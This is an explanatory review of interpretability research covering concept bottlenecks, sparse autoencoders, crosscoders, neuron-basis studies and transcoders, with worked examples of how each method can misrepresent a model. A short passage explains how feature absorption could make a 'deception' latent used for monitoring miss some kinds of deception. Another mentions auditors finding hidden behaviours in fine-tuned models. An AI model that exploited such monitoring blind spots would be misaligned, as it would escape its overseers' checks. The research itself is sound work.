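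The results are mixed. Four measures of interpretability improved as the small models used more computing. In Steerling-8B, 87.6% of the output came through concepts, but this includes unnamed concepts. A model that used only unnamed ones could score 100%, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the output a person could read. Madsen and colleagues tried removing ε, which would have raised the figure to 100%, but kept it because removing it reduced capability too much. An AI judge rated how well each named concept matched the words it promoted, with an average score of 3.77 out of 5.

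In the last third of the main training run, the named and unnamed parts also became more entangled. The team could not reliably steer a late version of the model by changing its concepts. They attributed this to not having made such changes during training, so the problem may be fixable.

### When the concepts fit the domain

An ontology is the set of categories that a person or model uses to divide up a subject. One argument holds that how much legibility harms a model's performance depends on how well the chosen ontology fits the subject. Neural networks work well partly because training can settle on whatever categories suit the data, including ones that people may not recognise. A designer can push training towards familiar categories instead. A light push leaves the network about as messy as before, while a hard push weakens it by removing flexibility it needs. But if the subject really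 does divide into the designer's categories, the constraint helps training, and the model can become both more readable and more accurate.

The bird results partly fit this argument. A λ of 0.01 left the concepts almost useless as a description, while a λ of 1 reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points. But the 112 concepts contained everything the photographs showed about the species, and predicting them in sequence recovered most of the lost accuracy without changing the list. A loss of accuracy can therefore come from how a network handles the concepts, and doesn't prove that the concepts are wrong.

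The argument also implies that good concepts can improve accuracy, but less evidence supports this. In the hospital records, the network predicted an early warning score, which adds points for signs such as severe low blood pressure (3 points) or mild fever (1 point). Havasi and colleagues used 22 such signs as concepts. The hard network that predicted them in sequence did best on both the score (48.5%, against at most 48.0% for the soft models) and the concepts (41.0% against 38.7%). The margins are small, and the comparison didn't include a network without a bottleneck.

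The ten knee concepts also fit their task well. Their true values predicted the osteoarthritis grade with an error of 0.16, compared with 0.42 for the best networks using the X-rays. But doctors constructed the scales for both outcomes from signs they already recognised, so it is not surprising that medical concepts fit. Survival is not a scale built from such signs, and the concepts that best predict it may not have names yet.

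The argument leaves out the option of side channels. A network with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed units was both accurate and responsive to corrections, although part of it remained unreadable. Steerling-8B is a weak test of the argument because its unnamed concepts and remainder can also make up for a poor choice of named ones.

In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote distinguishes two forms of interpretability by design in medicine. The strong form uses a simple model throughout, while the moderate form combines deep learning with interpretable parts. Grote argues that the strong form may not be feasible but that the moderate form is more promising, citing a mammogram network that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. The ontology argument suggests that the strong form is less promising because a fully readable image model would need human categories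 for every step from pixels to diagnosis, and doctors don't have categories for most of those steps. A concept bottleneck needs them only near the end, where doctors already use them.

But leakage also occurs there, since the scores pass from the unreadable part of the network to the readable part. Grote says that opacity matters in medicine because it's harder to tell whether an opaque model will work elsewhere and when a clinician should overrule it. Leakage can cause both problems in a model that looks transparent. A clinician who reads "bone spurs: 0.71" can't tell how much of the number reflects bone spurs, and correcting it may make the prediction worse. If the score also reflects something like the side markers in the COVID-19 X-rays, the clinician can't tell that from the list of concepts.

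Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely weaken corrections under distribution shift, but correctly points out that neural networks in general can learn misleading shortcuts. Still, a familiar medical label may make a clinician less likely to look for a shortcut. A hospital that relies on clinicians to correct the model therefore has good reason to prefer hard concepts. In the bird tests, hard concepts lowered accuracy by about one percentage point when the concept list was complete, but keeping out unnamed information lowered it by 26 points when the list had only 22 concepts.

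## Do sparse dictionaries show the concepts a model uses?

Concept bottlenecks and Steerling-8B have named concepts because their designers built them in. Most language models don't, so researchers have to look for concepts in a model's activations after training. They first tried to read single units, called neurons. But many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as the cats' heads, car bodies and bees in the earlier example. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) therefore concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. When a rater scored the neurons of a small language model for readability, on a scale that went up to 14, the median neuron got 0 because the rater had no idea what it represented.

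### More concepts than neurons

The leading explanation was superposition. A network may need to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. It could do so by representing each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons, and letting the directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, describes a small network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

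Overlap causes errors. Suppose two neurons represent five concepts as arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle. If the first and third concepts are active together, the sum of their arrows points in the same direction as the second arrow and has a length of 0.62. The network could then respond as if the second concept were weakly active. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once.

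Sparse autoencoders use this to try to separate the concepts again. The method builds on decades of research on sparse coding, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input, which in this case is another model's activations. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call its hidden units latents, and reserve "features" for the concepts in the model that the latents are supposed to match. For each token, which is a word or part of one, the autoencoder works in two steps:

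1. The encoder turns the model's activations x into a list of latent activations z, most of which are zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's fixed direction, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂.

Training adjusts both steps to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a legibility penalty, called an L1 penalty, which is lower when fewer latents are active and their activations are weaker. Some newer autoencoders instead set a fixed limit on the number of active latents. The latents' directions form a dictionary, and people label each latent by reading the text that activates it.

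In encouraging early results, latents had a median score of 12 on Anthropic's 14-point interpretability scale. But neither term of the training objective compares the latents with the concepts the model uses. A readable latent is only weak evidence that the model uses the corresponding concept, because autoencoders can also do well on common measures when the network's weights are random.

The reconstructions also lost a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with reconstructions from the best autoencoders then available usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many papers made the loss look small by reporting it on a linear scale. Bushnaq argued that a dictionary could miss half of a model's features and still raise the model's prediction error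 only slightly.

### Why "starts with S" goes silent on "short"

A dictionary can be wrong even if it reconstructs the activations perfectly. Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", with directions f₁ and f₂ that are perpendicular and have length 1. On the word "snake" the model's activation is f₁, and on "short" it is f₁ + f₂.

The obvious dictionary has one latent for each feature. On "short" both latents are active with strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. But training can reduce this penalty by changing the second latent's direction to f₁ + f₂ and having the encoder switch off the first latent whenever "short" appears.

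| Word | Activation | Separate latents | Penalty | Merged latents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | f₁ | 1 and 0 | λ | 1 and 0 | λ |
| "short" | f₁ + f₂ | 1 and 1 | 2λ | 0 and 1 | λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly. In the merged one, the latent that people would label "starts with S" does not activate on "short", even though that word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Many autoencoders require every direction to have length 1. The merged latent then needs a strength of 1.41 to reconstruct "short", which is still less than the total of 2 without merging.

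Absorption can also be partial. If the "short" latent takes over a share δ of the "starts with S" direction, the penalty on "short" is (2 − δ)λ, and the reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1. Suppose 25% of tokens start with S, including 5% that are "short". The average penalty is then

λ[0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ)]

which falls from 0.30λ with no absorption to 0.25λ with full absorption. In the earlier example of a decision tree, training dropped the exception only when λ was high enough to outweigh the extra errors. Absorption causes no reconstruction error, so any λ above zero favours it. A lower penalty weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

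Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoder learned the features without error when they appeared independently, but absorption occurred when one feature appeared only alongside another. Absorption didn't require a strict hierarchy. A feature that appeared with its parent 95% of the time still reduced the activation of the parent's latent from 1 to 0.67 when both were present. Absorption also occurred in an autoencoder that limited the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength.

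The "short" example comes from Google's model Gemma 2 2B. In one of its public dictionaries, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", where latent 1085 was active instead. Latent 1085 pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 did, but it was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter feature on "short", but the dictionary represented that feature as part of latent 1085 instead of latent 6510.

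To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter directly from the model's activations using labelled examples. The absorption rate is the share of the probe's correct detections for which two things are true:

- all the main latents for that letter are silent;
- ablation shows that one other latent, which points partly in the probe's direction, matters far more than any other to the model's answer.

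Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and in three families of language model. Rates were higher in dictionaries with more latents and in those with fewer active at once. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it ignores partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied a word's first letter to a later position in the text. Researchers still use the measure, including in *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a dictionary designed for hierarchies of features.

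Absorption misleads anyone who uses a latent as a detector. Chanin and colleagues give the example of monitoring a model for bias or deception. A latent labelled "deception" could fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent. People usually label a latent by reading the passages that activate it most, which cannot show them the passages it misses. The user therefore doesn't know where the label stops being true, and the label fails the test for a harmless simplification. Comparing the latent with a probe would reveal the missed passages, but this requires labelled examples of the concept.

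Feature splitting is less serious. In another dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. A reader has to find both to track every word starting with L, but each label is correct and the two latents together cover the concept. The researchers point out that two latents may even be more useful than one for some purposes.

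### Too few active latents

A designer also has to choose how many latents can be active at once. Researchers call the average number active per token L0, and have usually treated it as a matter of taste, since lowering it makes the dictionary easier to read but less accurate. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a low L0 also changes what the latents represent.

The reason is easiest to see with two features that often occur together. Suppose that 60% of the text about umbrellas also mentions rain, and that the dictionary can use only one latent per token. When umbrellas are present, it uses its umbrella latent with a strength of 1. If training adds an amount a of the rain direction to that latent, the average squared error on this text is

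0.6(1 − a)² + 0.4a²

With a pure umbrella latent (a = 0), the reconstruction error is 0.6. The error falls to its minimum of 0.24 at a = 0.6, but the umbrella latent then indicates rain even when there is none. When two features rarely occur together, the latent for each picks up a negative amount of the other feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

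They tested this on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11, meaning that 11 latents were active on average, learned all the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the mean squared error was 2.73. The dictionary of true features, held to the same limit, had an error of 4.88. Someone who follows the common practice of choosing the autoencoder with the lowest error at a given sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. They also proved that when the limit is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

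Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, and lowering the limit during training corrected the rest. When an autoencoder started with too low a limit, raising it later did not fully correct the latents.

Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate this number from how similar the latents' directions are, because latents that mix in the same features point in similar directions. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply when L0, the average number of latents active per token, fell below about 200. Autoencoders near that level also did best on a set of over 100 classification tasks. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, even for large models, so their latents may be mixtures of features.

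The estimate is rough, and the right level may vary between concepts. Chanin and colleagues had found that first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B worked best with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. They used a different type of autoencoder and a single kind of task, so the two results don't directly conflict. But using an L0 of 200 for the whole model doesn't guarantee that every latent is correct.

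Mixing is worse than splitting because a mixed latent's label no longer describes what the latent represents. In steering, researchers strengthen a latent to change a model's behaviour. If the latent is mixed, they strengthen several features at once, possibly in a combination that never occurs in normal text.

### Concepts that do not fit the dictionary's geometry

These experiments assume that every feature is a single direction. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur and colleagues showed that each type of autoencoder also makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and can miss concepts that are arranged differently. In the standard type, a latent switches on when the activations cross a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a concept whose examples are surrounded by examples of other concepts. A type that always uses the same number of latents has trouble when some concepts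 need more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder without these two assumptions, and it found concepts that the others missed, but they don't expect any one design to suit every model.

Days of the week are a known example of a concept with more than one dimension. Some language models represent them as a ring, with each day at a different angle. Two perpendicular axes are enough to describe the ring, but most days then need two active latents, with a combined strength of up to 1.41. If each day has its own latent, only one is active at a time, with a strength of 1, so the sparsity penalty is lower with seven latents than with two axes.

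The seven latents correctly identify which day the model is representing, and their only drawback for that purpose is a longer list. The angles between their directions still preserve the ring, but a reader who sees seven separate labels may not think to check them. If the model computes "three days after Monday" by moving around the ring, a reader who wants to know how it does so could wrongly conclude that it stores seven unrelated facts.

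A 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its research on how models work internally, argues that features with several dimensions would require few changes to existing methods. It describes the possibility that features don't behave linearly at all as much more serious. Linear features add together without changing one another, and a stronger activation means more of the same feature.

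Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found cases where both properties fail. Hewitt trained a single direction that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two directions that each produced one behaviour alone but an unrelated third behaviour when added together. A dictionary gives each direction one label, and no single label would be right for the four-task direction at every strength.

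Hewitt searched for directions with these effects, so the experiments show that such directions can exist, but not that models commonly use them. Hewitt also accepts that methods based on linearity often work well. The results are a reason to test a latent at the strengths at which it will be used, instead of assuming that its label still holds.

### A concept that only looks new

Developers usually turn a language model into a chat assistant by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. To find out what fine-tuning added, researchers can use a crosscoder, an autoencoder for two models at once. Each latent has one activation and a separate direction for each model. If a latent's direction in the original model has zero length, the natural conclusion is that fine-tuning created the latent's concept.

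Minder and colleagues, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), found that the L1 penalty can produce this pattern for concepts that both models have. In a crosscoder, the penalty depends on a latent's activation multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and s in the original, and the latent's activation is 1. Training chooses the lengths a and b to minimise

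(1 − a)² + (s − b)² + λ(a + b)

The best value of a is 1 − λ/2. The best value of b is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4 and s = 0.15, the crosscoder gives the concept a length of 0.8 in the chat model and exactly zero in the original. Fine-tuning strengthened an existing concept, but the crosscoder shows it as a new one.

The same error can occur when a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ, and two separate latents, one for each model, have the same total penalty. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent, and a researcher who finds the chat model's separate latent may conclude that the concept is unique to that model.

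Minder and colleagues checked for both problems by measuring how well each supposedly new latent also accounted for the original model's activations. In a comparison of the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder wrongly classified many latents as new. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so it doesn't push short ones to zero. It also counts two separate latents as two, so a shared latent uses less of the limit on active latents. This crosscoder wrongly classified far fewer concepts as new, and the latents that remained specific to the chat model included several for refusing requests and one for false information.

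The error under the L1 penalty would be harmless in a list of the chat model's concepts, because the model does have the concept, but it gives an auditor the wrong answer about what fine-tuning introduced. The BatchTopK rule fixes only this problem. Chanin and colleagues found absorption under BatchTopK, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the rule in most of their experiments on mixed latents.

### Going back to neurons

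Dictionaries would be worth these risks if neurons were unreadable, but several 2026 studies suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In a modern language model, each layer contains a block of neurons that adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that together produce a behaviour. Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B chose the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between "have" and "has", kept the top ones active, and set the others to their average values.

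About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 reproduced it almost perfectly. These circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoders. Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured a block's output, in which its neurons' activations are already mixed. Measuring the neurons directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of ranking the neurons closed the remaining gap.

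Neurons are part of the model, so using them involves no reconstruction error, and no sparsity penalty can absorb one into another. But Arora and colleagues' main test used four simple sentence patterns, with 40 test pairs for each. A small circuit may also be hard to read if each of its neurons does several unrelated things.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons don't have unrelated jobs. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activations. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many jobs that seem unrelated turn out to share a history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which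 doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata also disputes some of the original evidence for superposition. InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first studied it, had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. After changes to the architecture, but not to the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were readable. This suggests that the original architecture made the neurons unreadable, at least in that network. The 90% figure for language models is less certain. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

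A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct measurements. The researchers wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and asked a second model to use them to predict when the neurons would fire. The second model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though passages on a similar subject would be a harder test. In a separate experiment, setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. As with the one-split tree, an average can hide larger errors on rare cases. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

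*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats this experiment on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, even if they are all correct. A list that long makes the model harder to read but doesn't misrepresent it. The risk of misrepresentation returns when someone shortens the list, because they have to decide which neurons to leave out.

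*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. This neuron looks like a mixture of concepts when judged only by the texts that activate it, even though it has a single effect on the output. The automated description of those texts didn't mention "John".

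The 1% figure counts only what a neuron adds on one occasion, so more than 1% of neurons could have several uses. The figure also depends on the J-lens, a tool that translates activations into words. If the J-lens misses a neuron's second concept, the neuron will look more readable than it is. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions in the text distorts the J-lens, and they have since built an improved version.

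Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that language models probably compress many features into the residual stream, which has to carry information between all the layers, but not into the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, researchers can read the neurons directly instead of using a dictionary, but they still need some way to separate the features in the residual stream.

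Readable neurons also don't always make good detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who has such examples is probably better off training a classifier to find harmful text. Neurons are more useful for finding behaviour that nobody has thought to label, and in the same study they helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

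## Do sparse circuits show how a model computes?

A label such as "starts with S" describes what one part of a model represents. To explain an answer, researchers also need to trace how the units in a circuit activate one another. In an ordinary language model, thousands of densely connected units can contribute to a single word. Researchers use sparsity to make circuits readable, either by building a sparse imitation of a finished model and tracing circuits there, or by training the model itself with very few connections.

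### Imitating a computation

A sparse autoencoder can show what a model's activations contain at one point, but not how the next block of neurons uses it. A transcoder reads the block's input and predicts the block's output through a wide layer of latents, only a few of which are active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, kept the autoencoder's L1 penalty but replaced the reconstruction error with the error in predicting that output. Swapping every block for its transcoder produces a replacement model. Circuits in this model are fairly easy to trace because the effects of earlier latents on a later one add together.

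In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that the new objective was a more radical change than he and others at Anthropic realised at the time. An autoencoder describes a representation. In Olah's view, if its latents are readable and account for the activations, they may be inconvenient for studying the computation, but they won't mislead anyone about what the activations contain. Absorption suggests this is too generous, since a latent labelled "starts with S" can fail to activate on "short". A transcoder brings a further risk, because it can predict the right output by a different method from the model's. Similarly, many algorithms sort a list correctly, so you can't tell from the sorted list which one the computer ran.

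Olah also argues that the methods can't differ too much, because each transcoder has to reproduce the model's state after a single layer. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program.

### A point the model never memorised

Olah tested this with a function simple enough to know completely. It takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two neurons per number can do this exactly:

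|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Olah trained transcoders on lists in which some numbers were zero and the rest were random values between −1 and 1. They learned almost exactly this solution.

He then repeated one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a latent that activated on p and output p, and the latents for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer activated on p. The transcoder had memorised a data point, although the function it was imitating treats p like any other list.

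This happens because the memorising latent has a lower sparsity penalty. The correct solution needs three active latents on p, each with a strength of 1, so its penalty is 3λ. The memorising latent produces the same output alone. Its output direction, (1, 1, 1), has a length of 1.73, so its penalty is 1.73λ if the penalty multiplies activation by length, and only λ if the penalty counts active latents, which is closer to what Olah used. Both solutions are exactly right on p, so their reconstruction error there is the same. Olah found that whether such latents formed depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

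The two solutions give different outputs once the input changes. Suppose the memorising latent activates when the first three numbers add up to more than 2, with a strength equal to the excess. On p the excess is 1, and the output is correct. If the third number falls to 0.7, the function returns (1, 1, 0.7), but the latent outputs (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). Because of the penalty, someone who trusted the transcoder would think that the function's first output depends on all three inputs, when it depends on only one.

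Real training text contains many repeated passages, and language models memorise some of them. A latent for one of these passages could therefore be accurate or an artefact, and it would look the same either way.

### Comparing responses to small changes

Olah's remedy relies on the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers, near p, the tables are:

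| | Function's response to inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Memorising latent's response |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Jacobian matching adds the squared differences between the two tables to the training objective. Here the added term would be 6 for the memorising latent and 0 for the correct solution. Computing the full tables for a real model would take too much computation, so Olah compares how the block and the transcoder respond to small random changes in their input, which gives the same result on average. In the toy example, Jacobian matching removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the three numbers stayed slightly distorted.

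A transcoder can also get a misleadingly good Jacobian match by using latents that have large weights but are barely active. These latents have a big effect on the Jacobian but add little to an L1 penalty. Olah also doesn't think a perfect match is desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that are also used for other concepts, the Jacobian will contain nine small responses that are side effects of the sharing, and a good explanation should leave them out. He asks readers to treat the whole note like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, with low confidence in every claim.

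Sparsity also limits how close the match can be. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) explains that a block of neurons responds to many independent directions of change at once, while a transcoder with 50 active latents can respond to at most 50. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the Jacobians of transcoders for an 18-layer language model seemed to match the original less well as the transcoders grew. They got a substantially better match at the same sparsity by replacing each latent with a small linear transformation, which can respond to many directions while being active only occasionally. But a transformation has no fixed output to label, and the team could not clearly interpret what some of them did.

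Lindsey and colleagues also describe a distortion in a real circuit. Their transcoders explained addition with latents for individual facts, such as one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to get a sum that ends in 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations of that arrangement. The separate latents give the right answers but hide this structure, much as seven separate latents can hide the circular arrangement of weekdays.

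The most detailed measurements come from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026), which examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their latents were near-copies of single neurons. In the later layers, these copies accounted for about half or more of all latent activity. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The neuron copies alone scored the same, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. The other latents were also less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second transcoder from a different random seed, most of the latents that reappeared were neuron copies.

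If Olah is right about shared neurons, a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 70% of the explanation is wrong. Comparing the two groups of latents is more informative, because the same limit applies to both. The comparison suggests that researchers could have read the most trustworthy part of a transcoder from the neurons. The other latents may still be useful. For 76% of the two-word phrases in one test, the best transcoder latent responded most strongly to the phrase itself, and almost no neuron did. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such concepts.

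### Two steps rewritten as one

A concept such as "Copenhagen" often appears in several consecutive layers, and ordinary transcoders give it a new latent in each one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) removed this repetition with cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer's block and all later blocks. This shortened the average path between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

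Ameisen and colleagues noticed that the shorter path could omit part of the model's computation. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two concepts reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder moved the Copenhagen latents to the first layer, and the mutual reinforcement disappeared. If that reinforcement does occur in the original model, they say, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the model.

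Comparing outputs can't establish whether a sparse circuit shows how a model computes. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the transcoder's errors and hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how the model moves information between words. The corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match doesn't show whether it uses the same mechanism.

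The researchers changed activations in both the original model and the replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The researchers use circuits from the replacement model as hypotheses to test on the original. In their case studies, the tests usually had the predicted effect, but each test changed several latents at once and checked the results only roughly.

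A small network can show what goes wrong. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set a network's weights by hand so that they would know its true mechanism. It has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and it works out

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer checks each pair:

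- e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The values g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only if both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second, because it had replaced the model's two steps with a lookup table. Four latents in the first layer each activated for one of the four inputs whose answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Four others activated for inputs in which a pair matched. Ordinary transcoders, which can't write to later layers, recovered the real second step.

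On the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, e and h are both 1 in the real network, so i is 1. If someone sets h to 0 before the second layer, i becomes ReLU(1 − 1), which is 0. In the cross-layer account, the first layer has already written the answer, so changing h has no effect. The account predicts the network's answer correctly on every input that exists, but it is wrong about this intervention, so it would mislead anyone who wants to know which step to change.

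### Why the shortcut costs less

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues apply to each latent is

λ · tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where a is the latent's activation, c is a constant, and ‖W‖ is the combined length of the directions it writes in, one for each layer. Lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras's rule, so N directions of length 1 have a combined length of √N. Writing to four layers therefore gives a latent a length of 2, and writing to sixteen gives it a length of 4. Separate latents for each layer would have total lengths of 4 and 16.

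The tanh function further reduces the penalty on the shortcut because it levels off at 1. If c · a is 1, four separate latents incur a total penalty of 4λ × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05λ, while one latent that writes to four layers incurs λ × tanh(2) ≈ 0.96λ. Some transcoders instead limit the number of active latents, and extra directions don't count against that limit.

This discount is useful when a concept actually persists through several layers, since one latent should then represent it once. But the objective gives the same discount to a latent that skips a step. Lange and colleagues think a transcoder can't easily get the benefit without the risk of skipped steps.

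A lookup table needs more latents than a step-by-step computation, so shortcuts should be less likely in harder problems. A version of the toy network with ten pairs would need 20 neurons in its first layer and one in its second, but a lookup table would need 1,024 latents just for the inputs whose answer is "true". Lange and colleagues accept that shortcuts may be impractical for complicated computations. However, they may still be practical in some cases, because cross-layer transcoders can have millions of latents and a real model's inputs may include only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

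They looked for signs of shortcuts in two language models. In GPT-2, a small, older model, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active latents as later layers. Ordinary transcoders with matched training had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the next word came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while ordinary transcoders spread it fairly evenly. Both results fit the theory, but neither is decisive, because correctly merging repeated concepts would also move activity to the early layers.

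Shabalin and Piotrowski add some preliminary support. In two public cross-layer transcoders, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in its own layer (correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models). This evidence is also only suggestive, because a latent that correctly merges the work of several layers might resemble single neurons less as well.

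Lange and colleagues propose adding up the lengths of a latent's directions layer by layer, so that the penalty for N directions grows with N instead of √N. They had not tested this. One researcher who tried a version of it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

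### How a model recalls a licence

The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a whole behaviour. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", which comes from the MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies a lot of free software.

Ordinary transcoders showed the model using general knowledge of language, with a small correction from memory. One group of latents promoted words about selling, such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". Another group recognised lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more of them, and only "sell" fits both groups. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent of the second group. Its circuit ran almost directly from the first two layers to the answer, as if the model had memorised the passage.

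Lange and colleagues tested the verb latents on other text. The latents activated in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 without such lists. Changing the latents made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers invented.

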